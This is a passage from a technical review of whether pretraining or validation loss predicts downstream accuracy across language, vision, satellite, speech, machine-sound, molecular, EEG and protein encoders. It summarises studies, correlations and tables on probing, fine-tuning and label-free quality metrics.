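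Lourie and colleagues also show that the relationship between loss and downstream performance depends heavily on the text used to measure the loss. When they measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 appeared much better than those trained on RedPajama at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the same switch reversed which corpus looked better. A likely reason is that C4 is mostly ordinary English, so a model trained on it predicts code poorly relative to how well it predicts English.

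Some apparent failures come from how the experiment was set up. Lourie and colleagues compared these results with results from 200 checkpoints in another project, whose models had 20 million to 1 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend was easier to see in the first project, which covered a wider range. Lourie and colleagues excluded another test, SIQA, because the first project's software contained wrong answers for it.

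### Forecasting a long run from its early checkpoints

A fit is most useful if it can predict the end of a training run from its beginning. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (May 2026) tested this in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, using a single run of OLMo-3-7B, an open language model. They fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and predicted accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into the run. One curve predicted accuracy from the loss on general web text, another from the number of training steps, and the third from what they call a proxy metric.

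To compute a proxy metric, the researchers ran the model over worked solutions to the test questions, written by a person or a stronger model. At each token, they recorded a statistic, such as whether the solution's next token was among the model's five most likely guesses. They then averaged the statistic over the solution, often giving more weight to certain tokens, such as rare ones. Different choices of statistic and weighting gave 80 possible metrics. For each test, they used the metric that extrapolated best within the early checkpoints.

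The table shows the final prediction's error, in percentage points of accuracy, on five of the ten tests and the average for all ten.

| Test | From loss | From training steps | From proxy metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 9.4 | 10.5 | 0.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 13.1 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.1 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 8.6 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of ten tests | 5.9 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

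On average, the loss predicted final accuracy no better than the number of training steps did. A good fit to the early checkpoints did not guarantee an accurate prediction. On HellaSwag, all three curves explained more than 90% of the variation in the early scores, but the curve based on loss missed the final score by 9.4 points. The proxy metrics were unreliable on some tests. All ten results come from one run, so the averages could differ for another model.

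Patel and colleagues attribute the proxies' advantage to the text they are measured on. One of the 80 metrics is ordinary cross-entropy on the worked solutions, so the problem may be less the use of a log loss than the choice to measure it on general web text. Qin and colleagues rely on the same idea when they score hard benchmarks by the loss on the correct response.

Loss also predicted performance poorly in a broader comparison. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six difficult tests. The average rank correlation with accuracy was 0.36 for loss on web text and 0.81 for a combination of proxy metrics, where a positive value means that models with better metrics (for loss, lower values) tend to have higher accuracy. The comparison favored the combination, because they fitted it to accuracy scores from other tests, while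 the loss needed no scores. The models also differed in pretraining data and later training, so the low correlation is evidence against claim (c), the comparison across data and objectives, but is only weak evidence about models that share a corpus.

### Results after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is closer to the encoder-and-head case, because the model learns from labelled examples. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues pretrained a 3-billion-parameter T5 encoder-decoder model, then fine-tuned all of its weights to translate from English. They measured cross-entropy on reference translations and the BLEU score, which is based on how many short word sequences in the model's translation also occur in the reference.

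When the pretraining text was half English and half the target language, more pretraining improved both BLEU and the cross-entropy on the reference translations. With pretraining on English alone, followed by fine-tuning on 42 or 210 million tokens of English–French translation data, BLEU rose at first. Beyond a certain amount of pretraining, it fluctuated and sometimes fell, while the cross-entropy kept improving. Even a loss measured on the task itself, after fine-tuning, was therefore a poor predictor of translation quality in these cases.

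A mismatch between the pretraining data and the task could cause this failure but didn't always. Pretraining on German or Romanian alone also caused it for English–French translation, while pretraining on French alone didn't. For English–German translation, BLEU rose steadily even after pretraining on French or Romanian alone. When the fine-tuning set was very large (21 billion tokens for English–French), pretraining made little difference to BLEU, so there was little for any pretraining measure to predict.

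Isik and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining text but didn't plot BLEU against pretraining loss. The loss presumably kept falling, because every run used fresh text throughout. If so, lower pretraining loss in the English–French runs went with worse performance among checkpoints of a single run, which is claim (a).

Prompted scores aren't a reliable substitute for fine-tuned ones either. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference works, then fine-tuned them on the same set of instructions. For each of 20 benchmarks, they correlated the nine accuracies before fine-tuning with the nine after it. The average correlation was 0.49 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.59 for models with 1 billion. For the smaller models, the correlation was negative on two benchmarks, WinoGrande and MNLI. A correlation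 from nine points is very imprecise (for a value of 0.59, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9), so the averages are more reliable than the results for single benchmarks. These averages suggest that a loss that predicts prompted accuracy well may predict fine-tuned accuracy only moderately.

### How large the difference in loss has to be

For language models, the evidence best supports claim (b), and only in a limited form. Among models with similar architectures trained on the same corpus, a much lower validation loss is good evidence of a higher average score on prompted tests, as long as the models score above chance, but weaker evidence of a higher score on any single test.

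The size of the loss difference matters because the cleanest curves cover wide ranges of loss. According to Qin and colleagues' fitted scaling law, models with 14 million and 600 million parameters differ by about 1.3 nats per token. That is about 100 times the 0.012-nat gap in OLMo-2, where stronger weight decay led to higher loss but better fine-tuned results. A curve fitted over the wide range can't show which of two models that close in loss will perform better. If the models were trained on different corpora, even a large gap may mostly reflect which corpus is more like the validation text.

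## Evidence from images, speech and satellite data

Experiments on images, sound and satellite data are closer to the encoder-and-head case than most language results, because researchers usually freeze the encoder and train a linear probe on it. Their results also vary much more. In one set of image experiments, a corrected loss predicted the downstream ranking of encoders almost perfectly, while in a satellite study of 395 encoders, the loss barely predicted it.

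Next-pixel prediction loss is the closest image counterpart to a language model's loss. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on 32 × 32 pixel images and measured their next-pixel loss, their ImageNet accuracy and how well they completed an image from its top half. The best way to divide a compute budget between model size and data depended on the measure. As the budget grows, the optimal amount of data grows three to five times faster for image completion than for classification. The loss gives only one ranking of the models at each budget, so it can't identify both the best model for classification and the best model for image completion.

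### A loss designed to track accuracy

LeJEPA, the method that Balestriero and LeCun designed to have an informative loss, avoids a moving target by doing without a teacher network. Its loss has two terms:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{SIGReg}}$$

The first term is the squared distance between the vector for each view of an image and the average vector for the image's large crops. The second term, SIGReg, projects the vectors onto random directions and measures how far their distribution along each direction is from a standard normal distribution. A collapsed encoder gives every image the same vector, which makes the first term low but the second high.

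Balestriero and LeCun compared runs that differed in learning rate, weight decay, number of epochs and λ. Runs with lower training loss tended to have higher linear-probe accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 in magnitude. Dividing the loss by λ<sup>0.4</sup> raised this to nearly 0.99.

The correction helps because changing λ changes the loss even when the encoder stays the same. Suppose an encoder has a prediction term of 0.5 and a SIGReg term of 5. Its loss is 0.59 when λ is 0.02 and 0.95 when λ is 0.1, which is 61% higher. After the division, the two values are 2.8 and 2.4.

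These are the best figures for any joint-embedding loss, but the test was fairly easy. The runs varied widely in learning rate and length, so they probably included some poor encoders, which are easy to rank below good ones. The probe classified images from the pretraining dataset itself, so the correlation is weak evidence about transfer to other data. Balestriero and LeCun also found the exponent of 0.4 by comparing losses with accuracies, which requires labels, although roughly the same exponent worked on several datasets.

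*PEIRA* (2026), which proposes another joint-embedding method, also found a strong correlation for the SIGReg loss, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Each point in its plot is one epoch of one run, which tends to inflate the correlation. Final accuracy varied by only 0.8 points across the runs, which used λ values from 0.005 to 0.02. The plot omits values of 0.1 and above, which caused collapse in preliminary tests.

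### A falling loss and a declining encoder

A loss that ranks finished runs well can still be a poor guide to when to stop training. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, trained small vision transformers with a simplified version of LeJEPA on computer-generated images. Three known factors determined each image, apart from random grain. Two described the pattern's shape, and the third, called energy, mainly set its brightness. The two views of an image shared all three factors and differed only in grain. At each checkpoint, Kakati froze the encoder and measured how well a linear readout predicted the factors, using the average R² on new images.

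In nine of ten runs with the default settings, R² rose, dropped abruptly and never returned to its peak, while the training loss continued to fall. Every epoch used newly generated images, so overfitting to a fixed set can't explain the drop. In every run that declined, the checkpoint with the lowest loss came at or after the start of the drop. R² at that checkpoint was a median of 0.21 below its peak, the same shortfall as at the last checkpoint.

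The drop also appeared with small nonlinear heads, so it wasn't limited to linear probes. Nearly all the encoders lost the same combination of the three factors and kept the others readable. The redundancy gap doesn't explain why that combination was lost either, since both views contained every factor. Kakati prevented the drop by making the shapes in the two views only partly alike, but didn't establish why this worked.

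The decline also depended on the settings. It occurred in three of ten runs with the SIGReg weight that Balestriero and LeCun recommend, and in none with less grainy images. It also didn't occur in any of ten runs on the same images with a masked autoencoder, which reconstructs hidden patches. The experiment used tiny encoders and one image generator, so it doesn't show how common such declines are with photographs. But it is a clear counterexample to claim (a), which is about checkpoints from one run.

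### Why other image losses are harder to read

In self-distillation, the student's loss depends on how certain the teacher is. For a method such as DINO, let t be the teacher's probabilities over K outputs and s the student's. The loss for one image is

$$L = H(t) + \mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,s)$$

Only the second term measures how badly the student matches the teacher. A perfect student has a loss of 10 bits if the teacher spreads its probability evenly over 1,024 outputs, but 1 bit if the teacher spreads it evenly over two. The loss can therefore fall by 9 bits without the match improving.

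The second term alone doesn't help, because collapse makes it zero. The total loss doesn't reveal collapse either, since it is zero if the network always picks the same output and log K if it always gives every output equal probability. Contrastive losses have a fixed task, but their values depend on the temperature and the number of candidates, and they can't measure information beyond log N.

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, describe the losses of joint-embedding methods as uninformative and note that researchers had tuned all existing methods using labels. They and others therefore looked for an alternative to the loss that also needs no labels.

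### Measuring how widely the vectors spread

RankMe estimates how many directions the vectors effectively use. Garrido and colleagues put the projector's outputs for about 25,600 images into a matrix, one row per image, and compute its singular values σ<sub>k</sub>, which measure the spread along each direction. Apart from a tiny constant for numerical stability, the score is

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

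With four equal singular values, the score is 4. If one accounts for 97% of the total and the others for 1% each, the score is 1.2. A 1965 theorem by Cover motivates the score because it implies that a linear classifier can separate more sets of points when they occupy more dimensions.

Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 110 models from five methods and 11 datasets, varying settings such as temperature, loss weights and learning rate. Within a method, higher scores generally went with higher linear-probe accuracy, including on datasets the encoder had never seen. They found that a high score was necessary but not sufficient for good performance. On a dataset of car models, for example, the best encoder from one method did not have the highest score. They warned against using RankMe to compare different methods.

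Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, point out that multiplying the vectors by a matrix can change the singular values arbitrarily, and that even a random network may have a high rank. Their alternative discounts variation that doesn't help to tell images apart. It treats each image as its own class, with several augmented views as the members. Let Σ<sub>b</sub> be the covariance of the image averages and Σ<sub>w</sub> the average covariance of the views around their own image's average, plus a small constant on the diagonal. LiDAR applies the RankMe formula to the eigenvalues of

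$$\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$$

A direction counts for little if views of one image differ along it as much as different images do.

Thilak and colleagues compared the scores on I-JEPA encoders using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A positive value in the table means that encoders with higher scores tended to have higher linear-probe accuracy.

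| How the settings varied | RankMe | RankMe on augmented images | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| All at random | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

LiDAR did best when the settings varied one at a time, but RankMe on augmented images did better when they all varied at random. In the first test, the encoder with the highest RankMe score had an accuracy of 56.8%. Choosing the encoder by LiDAR or by RankMe on augmented images gave 67.9%, and the best available encoder reached 70.6%. Much of LiDAR's advantage over ordinary RankMe may therefore come from using augmented images rather than from comparing variation within and between images.

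Later tests are less encouraging. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) applied seven such measures, including RankMe but not LiDAR, to 260 vision models and six datasets. The study computed RankMe on the encoder's output because published models often come without their projector. The most reliable measure was intrinsic dimension, which uses distances between neighbouring points to estimate how many directions the data vary in locally. But the reliability of every measure depended on the architecture and the training objective. The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value appeared to predict linear-probe accuracy only because it affected the method used to fit the probe, and the correlation disappeared with a nearest-neighbour classifier.

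Kakati's runs provide a stricter test because we know when each encoder got worse. RankMe rose during the decline; it measures how evenly a representation spreads across directions, not which information those directions hold. Choosing a checkpoint by RankMe, LiDAR or loss each lowered R² by a median of 0.21. Eight of 11 label-free signals ranked the declining runs above the stable ones at every checkpoint after the drop began. Standard methods for detecting sudden changes detected at most 9 of 26 declines within ten epochs.

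### 395 satellite encoders

In the largest test of a joint-embedding loss, Ball, Feng and colleagues (2026, *TESSERA v2*) pretrained 395 encoders on satellite data with Barlow Twins. Each example is a year of Sentinel-2 optical and Sentinel-1 radar observations of one 10-metre square on the ground. The two views are random selections of 8 or 16 observations from that year, so the encoder has to produce similar vectors from different dates, some of them cloudy.

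The runs combined 16 encoder widths (7 to 278 million parameters), four projector widths and between 30,000 and 3.2 billion examples. The runs spanned nine compute budgets, the largest about 5,600 times the smallest. Ball and colleagues tested every encoder on 15 tasks, such as recognising crops, detecting changes in land cover and estimating evaporation. They adjusted classification accuracy for chance, used R² for tasks with numerical answers and averaged the 15 results into one score.

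Across all 395 runs, the Pearson correlation between held-out loss and score was −0.18, and the rank correlation was −0.16. Lower loss went with better performance, but only weakly, and a linear fit explains about 3% of the variation in score. This is surprisingly low for such a wide range of budgets, because extra compute should normally improve both.

The pooled figure mixes encoder sizes, projector widths and amounts of data, so Ball and colleagues also computed the rank correlation within each budget. It ranged from −0.25 to +0.07, with a mean of −0.08. Each budget contains only 17 to 58 runs, so a moderate correlation within one of them is possible, but these results are inconsistent with a strong correlation that holds across budgets. Encoder size, projector width and the amount of data still vary within a budget, and the study doesn't report the correlation for encoders that share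 all three.

### Does the normalisation make the losses comparable?

The Barlow Twins loss grows with the projector's width P, so Ball and colleagues divided it by

$$P + \lambda P(P-1)$$

where λ is 0.005. This is the loss when every diagonal entry of the correlation matrix is 0 and every other entry is 1. The division removes most of the effect of size, but it also changes the balance between the loss's two sums. The first term makes up 9% of the divisor when P is 2,048 and only 1% when P is 16,384.

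For example, suppose the average squared error is 0.1 on the diagonal and 0.005 elsewhere. The normalised loss is then 0.013 for the narrower projector and 0.006 for the wider one, even though the averages are the same. The loss ranged from 0.004 to 0.046 across the whole sweep, so projector width could account for a noticeable part of that variation. Training also included a second term, based on mixtures of two examples, which the recorded loss omits. These problems may have weakened the correlation, but they would also affect a laboratory that compared its encoders by this normalised loss.

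### The cost of choosing by loss

To express the result in compute, Ball and colleagues picked two encoders at each budget, the one with the lowest loss and the one with the highest score. The average difference in score was 0.0486. Among the highest-scoring encoders, ten times more compute raised the score by 0.0886. Making up the difference with compute would therefore take

$$10^{\,0.0486/0.0886} \approx 3.5$$

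times as much, with a 95% interval of about 2.6 to 5.5. They summarise this as a penalty of two to five times.

The estimate is probably somewhat high, because the top-scoring encoder at each budget may have scored highest partly by chance. Scores from repeated runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.008. If chance accounted for 0.016 of the average difference, the penalty would be about 2.3.

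Choosing by loss would also have led to a different design. The encoder size with the best score grew as compute to the power 0.36, while the size with the lowest loss grew as compute to the power 0.02. From the smallest budget to the largest, the best-scoring size grows about 22-fold and the lowest-loss size grows about 20%. Ball and colleagues used the score-based rule to build encoders with 0.5, 1 and 2 billion parameters. These scored 0.572, 0.596 and 0.608, in line with the extrapolation and above every encoder in the sweep.

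They propose four reasons for the weak correlation:

- The 15 tasks depend on different properties of the representation.
- Clouds and satellite orbits cause much of the variation in the loss but have no bearing on the tasks.
- The optical and radar sensors measure different physical quantities and have different kinds of noise.
- An encoder can lower a redundancy-reduction loss by ignoring differences between views in ways that don't help with the tasks.

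Ball and colleagues don't test these explanations separately. They could check the first by reporting a correlation for each task instead of one for the average score. They limit their conclusion to Barlow Twins encoders for single pixels and don't claim it holds for masked prediction of whole satellite images.

The choice of head can change the ranking of encoders here as well. On a set of city-mapping tasks, another model, OlmoEarth-L, did slightly better than the final TESSERA model with a linear probe, but TESSERA did better with a small convolutional head, which can also use the surrounding pixels.

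### Estimating information in speech without labels

Speech encoders train on different targets, so their losses can't be compared directly. HuBERT predicts cluster labels for masked audio, wav2vec 2.0 picks the right code from a set of candidates, and DinoSR predicts codes produced by a moving average of itself. *Revisiting Self-Supervised Learning of Speech Representation from a Mutual Information Perspective* (Liu, Yeh and Glass, 2024) evaluates all of them on the same task after pretraining.

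They pass a recording through the frozen encoder twice, once with 75% of it masked and once intact, to get Z<sub>a</sub> and Z<sub>b</sub>. They sort the vectors in Z<sub>b</sub> into 50 clusters and train a small probe to predict the cluster from Z<sub>a</sub>. If c(Z<sub>b</sub>) is the cluster and L<sub>probe</sub> the probe's log loss, then

$$I(Z_a;Z_b) \;\geq\; H\big(c(Z_b)\big) - L_{\text{probe}}$$

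There are only 50 clusters, so their entropy is easy to estimate. Each estimate takes less than five minutes on an ordinary processor and needs no transcripts. For comparison, Liu, Yeh and Glass used labels to compute a similar bound on the information about phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. The error rates in the table come from prediction heads on frozen encoders.

| Encoder | Information between views (bits) | Phoneme information (bits) | Phoneme errors | Word errors |
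|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, base | 1.13 | 3.50 | 5.74% | 6.43% |
| HuBERT, base | 2.04 | 3.73 | 5.41% | 6.42% |
| WavLM, base | 2.05 | 3.80 | 4.84% | 6.21% |
| DinoSR, base | 2.10 | 3.83 | 3.21% | 4.71% |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 1.67 | 3.81 | 4.75% | 3.75% |
| HuBERT, large | 2.08 | 3.85 | 3.53% | 3.62% |
| WavLM, large | 2.40 | 3.87 | 3.06% | 3.44% |

Among models of the same size, those with more information between views always make fewer errors. The relationship is weaker across sizes. For example, the large wav2vec 2.0 has less information between views than the base HuBERT but makes far fewer word errors. Across all seven models, the rank correlation between this information and the number of errors is −0.89 for phoneme errors and −0.71 for word errors.

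This is promising evidence for comparing encoders with different objectives, but it comes from seven models and uses a new measurement rather than the pretraining loss. The clusters also come from each encoder's own output, so an encoder that kept only the speaker's identity could score well, because the masked and intact versions have the same speaker, yet be useless for recognising words.

In a second family of models, which predict upcoming sound from past sound, the layer with the highest estimate was the best of three in every model, but the estimate didn't rank all the layers correctly. In one model, the estimate was slightly higher for the third layer than for the first (2.9 vs. 2.8 bits), but the third layer had more phoneme errors (28.4% vs. 25.4%). The estimate also depends heavily on how much of the sound is masked. For one DinoSR checkpoint, it was 3.6 bits with 55% masked and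 0.4 bits with 95% masked. It rose similarly during training at each masking level, so checkpoints can be compared using a single fixed level.

In *Rethinking Speech Representation Aggregation in Speech Enhancement*, Han, Lee and Lee (2026) extended the labelled phoneme measure to noisy speech. They didn't use the label-free estimate because noise might make the clusters meaningless. Their system removes noise from recordings using a weighted sum of the layers of a frozen speech encoder. They either trained the weights together with the noise remover or chose them beforehand to maximise phoneme information.

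With HuBERT, the second method raised phoneme information from 3.30 to 3.49 bits and lowered the word error rate on the cleaned recordings from 6.6% to 6.1%. With wav2vec 2.0, it raised phoneme information from 3.08 to 3.32 bits, but the error rate also rose, from 6.3% to 6.5%. So even measuring phoneme information directly, using labels, didn't reliably predict which representation would work better in a larger system.

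### Listening for faulty machines

Factories have many recordings of working machines but few of machines about to fail. Engineers who want to detect faults by sound therefore train encoders on other tasks, called proxy tasks, using only normal recordings, and hope that the learned representation will also reveal faults. In *Quantitative Analysis of Proxy Tasks for Anomalous Sound Detection*, Shin and Lee (2026) tested whether encoders that do better on a proxy task also detect faults better.

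They used nine types of machine and judged frozen representations with a linear probe tested on the machine settings it was trained on, a linear probe tested on settings it wasn't trained on, and the distance from normal recordings. The table leaves out their exercises that use labels identifying individual machines. A positive rank correlation means that encoders that did better on the exercise tended to be better at detecting faults.

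| Exercise and measure | Encoders | Probe, same settings | Probe, new settings | Distance from normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, error | 9 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.78 |
| Separating mixed sounds, sound quality | 8 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| SimCLR, evenness of spread | 5 | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| SimSiam, evenness of spread | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

None of the study's 21 correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This is weak evidence against a link, because the groups of encoders are small. With five encoders, even a perfect correlation has a p-value of 0.017, which remains significant after correction only if at least six other tests give results about as strong. Most of the correlations in the table are positive, but Shin and Lee caution that the encoders in each group also differ in size, which could affect both measures.

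The reconstruction model with the lowest error scored 61.7% at detecting faults on new settings, and the one with the highest error scored 61.8% (50% is chance). The model that separated sounds best scored 62.8% on the same test, while one with clearly worse sound quality scored 69.5%.

For two of the machines, Shin and Lee also compared checkpoints from the same runs. On new settings, the checkpoint with the lowest training loss typically scored 2 to 5 points below the best one. Choosing checkpoints by test performance on the exercise itself was no better overall. For separating the sounds of pumps it was worse, with a median score of 70.1%, compared with 77.2% when choosing by lowest training loss.

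## Evidence from molecules, proteins and brain recordings

Shin and Lee compared checkpoints for only two machines. Studies of molecules and brain recordings have followed single training runs across 36 and 23 labelled tasks respectively, and found the same kind of reversal, in which the loss kept falling after downstream performance had begun to get worse. Protein models also show a reversal, but in a test without a trained head.

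### Molecules: size, data and training time

Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES, in which ethanol is CCO. In a February 2026 study, Sagawa and Kojima used BERT's masking procedure to pretrain encoders on the SMILES strings of about 1.1 billion molecules from two public databases. They tested the encoders on 36 tasks, such as predicting toxicity, solubility or the energy of a molecule's electrons. Both the linear probe and the fine-tuned head took the average of the final layer's vectors as input.

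They ran three experiments, each of which changed one factor:

- Model size: seven encoders with 0.06 to 204 million parameters, all trained for four epochs on 42.4 billion tokens.
- Data: five training sets with 0.7 to 42.4 billion tokens, all with a 4.87-million-parameter encoder.
- Training time: 17 checkpoints from one four-epoch run of that encoder, starting with the untrained network.

The loss on a fixed validation set fell steadily in all three. Sagawa and Kojima express every downstream score so that lower is better, for example by subtracting classification scores from 1. A positive rank correlation therefore means lower loss goes with better performance. The table summarises their 36 correlations for each experiment.

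| What varied | Fine-tuning, median | Fine-tuning, negative tasks | Linear probe, median | Linear probe, negative tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.96 | 0 of 36 | 0.93 | 4 of 36 |
| Data | 0.50 | 9 of 36 | 0.60 | 5 of 36 |
| Training time | −0.46 | 26 of 36 | −0.11 | 22 of 36 |

The study's text reports a negative correlation on 26 tasks for linear probes when training time varied, but its results table lists 26 for fine-tuning and 22 for probes. By either count, lower loss went with worse performance on most tasks.

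The strong correlations for model size partly reflect how poor the smallest encoders were. On a test of whether a molecule can cross from the blood into the brain, the fine-tuned score rose from 72.7 for the smallest encoder to 93.5 for the third smallest (50 is chance). It stayed between 92.3 and 93.5 for the larger encoders, although the largest has almost 90 times as many parameters as the third smallest. On a test of whether a molecule blocks HIV, the score kept rising with size and reached 84.0. The weakest correlations, between 0.32 and 0.39, were for six tasks that involve the energy needed to excite a molecule. On one of these, the average error fell as encoder size increased to 4.87 million parameters, then rose slightly.

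The data experiment is harder to interpret. With only five encoders, only a perfect correlation is statistically significant. Every encoder also trained for four epochs, so more data meant more updates. Performance typically improved between 0.7 and 2.7 billion tokens, but the gains shrank or reversed at 5.3 billion.

In the third experiment, downstream performance peaked before the end of the first epoch. The last three epochs, which used three quarters of the compute, lowered the loss without improving on that peak. The 17 checkpoints come from a single run, so they don't show how much the timing of the peak would vary between runs. The design does rule out some explanations that apply elsewhere. For example, the learning rate was constant after a short warm-up, so a falling learning rate can't have caused the decline.

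Sagawa and Kojima also measured the masked-prediction loss on the molecules from the labelled tasks, without using the labels, and it fell steadily too. So a mismatch between the pretraining and task molecules probably didn't cause the reversal, and measuring the loss on the task's own inputs wouldn't have helped choose a checkpoint.

### Flatness and gradient distance

Two alternatives to the loss predicted downstream performance no better. One was the trace of the Hessian, which Liu and colleagues used to measure flatness. In the molecule run, the trace fell almost steadily during training, so it ranked the checkpoints in nearly the same order as the loss and failed to predict performance on many of the same tasks.

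Increasing sharpness is unlikely to have caused the decline, because the encoder was getting flatter while its performance got worse. This doesn't refute Liu and colleagues' theory, since the checkpoints had different losses.

The other alternative compares two gradients at a checkpoint. One is the average gradient of the pretraining loss, g<sub>pre</sub>, and the other is the average gradient of the labelled task's loss, g<sub>task</sub>. The distance between them is

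$$d = \frac{\|g_{\text{task}} - g_{\text{pre}}\|}{\|g_{\text{pre}}\|\,\|g_{\text{task}}\|}$$

A small distance is supposed to mean that pretraining moves the weights in a direction that also helps with the task. But the formula depends on the size of the gradients as well as their directions. Halving both gradients doubles the distance without changing the angle between them. This may be one reason Sagawa and Kojima found that the distance followed a similar course on very different tasks. They also found that the distance correlated only weakly with linear-probe performance and didn't reliably predict fine-tuned performance.

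Sagawa and Kojima also plotted the weights of the final transformer block in two dimensions, before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models stayed close to their starting checkpoints, and the solutions differed between checkpoints and between tasks. This is a problem for a measure that assumes one general direction towards a good solution, although a two-dimensional plot can hide a lot of movement. They recommend testing checkpoints on a small labelled validation set instead.

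### Brain recordings over fifty epochs

*LaBraM at Scale*, from November 2026, reports similar declines for EEG. The team pretrained ten encoders with 5.8 million to 1.97 billion parameters and tested them on 23 tasks, including sleep staging, emotion recognition and the detection of imagined movements. Each of the paper's three collections of recordings has its own tokeniser, so losses are comparable only within a collection.

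The table covers four runs. Each cell gives fine-tuned accuracy first and linear-probe accuracy second, both averaged over the 23 tasks. Accuracy is balanced, so every class counts equally.

| Encoder | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 30 epochs | 40 epochs | 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atom, 5.8M parameters | 54.1 / 52.6 | 55.1 / 53.4 | 54.8 / 53.3 | 54.5 / 52.6 | 54.7 / 52.7 |
| Atom, 46M | 58.0 / 54.0 | 57.9 / 53.7 | 59.1 / 54.1 | 56.8 / 53.6 | 57.1 / 53.5 |
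| Molecule, 5.8M | 55.5 / 53.0 | 55.8 / 52.3 | 56.5 / 52.1 | 56.7 / 51.7 | 55.3 / 51.7 |
| Molecule, 46M | 58.7 / 53.4 | 58.7 / 53.6 | 56.7 / 53.3 | – | – |

The team's main example is the 46-million-parameter Atom encoder. Between 30 and 50 epochs, its loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079, while its fine-tuned accuracy fell from 59.05% to 57.07%. This comparison probably exaggerates the decline, because the team picked the 30-epoch checkpoint for having the highest average fine-tuned score on the test data, and that score may be high partly by chance. The 50-epoch checkpoint is only 0.9 points below the 10-epoch one.

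The decline is also uneven, with accuracy falling on 14 tasks and rising on nine. Accuracy at detecting Parkinson's disease fell from 55.5% to 37.1%, which accounts for 40% of the average drop. Without this task, the average drop would be 1.2 points. Its dataset has only 31 people, with about three in each test split. Overlap between the pretraining and test recordings doesn't seem to explain the decline, because accuracy fell by 1.6 points on the nine tasks with no known overlap.

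The small Molecule encoder provides better evidence of a reversal. Between 10 and 50 epochs, its loss fell from 8.322 to 7.949, but its linear-probe accuracy also fell, from 52.98% to 51.71%. Accuracy fell on 18 of the 23 tasks and rose on four. The largest rise, almost nine points, was on a task with only 16 test examples in one split. Without that task, the average drop would be 1.7 points instead of 1.3.

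As the loss fell between 10 and 40 epochs of the same run, fine-tuned accuracy rose by 1.2 points while linear-probe accuracy fell by 1.3. The extra training would have helped an engineer who planned to fine-tune the encoder, but one who planned to freeze it should have stopped at 10 epochs.

These changes are small compared with the noise. In a related experiment, where the LaBraM team connected the frozen encoders to a language model and trained it on all 23 tasks together, the average score mostly varied by one to two points between seeds. Averaging each score in the table over three seeds and using the same data splits for all checkpoints removes only part of the noise.

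### When probing and fine-tuning disagree

In the LaBraM results, the ranking of pretrained encoders also depends on the head. Among 26 encoders, 80 of the 325 possible pairs (24.6%) changed order between linear probing and fine-tuning. For example, the encoder CodeBrain beat REVE Large 53.1% to 52.3% with a linear probe, but lost 53.2% to 55.4% after fine-tuning. On individual tasks, 37.4% of the comparisons changed order.

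A loss that ranked all 26 encoders perfectly for fine-tuning would still misorder almost a quarter of the pairs for linear probing. Some of these reversals are probably due to noise, since many encoders have nearly equal scores. The whole set can't be ranked by loss, because only ten of the encoders are the team's new ones and the others used different data and objectives. Of the 12 pairs of the team's encoders that were trained on the same collection, two changed order between fine-tuning and linear probing. Both include the 369-million-parameter Quark encoder, which was trained with an unusually small batch.

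The results also depended on which of two linear probes was used. One averaged the vectors for all patches of a recording, and the other kept the patches separate and used a larger linear layer. Across the 26 encoders, keeping the patches separate raised average accuracy from 44.7% to 49.6%, but it also raised the share of pairs that disagreed with fine-tuning from 21.8% to 30.2%. For each task, the main results use whichever version had the higher test score, which inflates the probe scores somewhat, in addition to the effect of choosing training settings on test data.

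Larger encoders had higher fine-tuned scores in all three collections. Going from the smallest encoder to one with 369 million parameters raised the score by 1.6 points on Quark, 2.6 on Atom and 2.7 on Molecule. With linear probes, the gains were smaller on Atom and Molecule, and the score on Quark fell by half a point. As with molecules, making the encoder larger improved fine-tuned performance more reliably than training it for longer.

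### Proteins: scoring mutations without a head

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Biologists often use them to predict whether a mutation will damage a protein, and they can do so without any labelled examples. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method for masked models. To score a change from amino acid a to amino acid b at position i, the method masks that position and computes

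$$s = \log p(x_i = b \mid \text{rest}) - \log p(x_i = a \mid \text{rest})$$

When a protein has several mutations, the method adds up their scores. Researchers check how well the scores agree with laboratory measurements. ProteinGym, a standard collection of such measurements, includes 217 experiments on amino acid substitutions.

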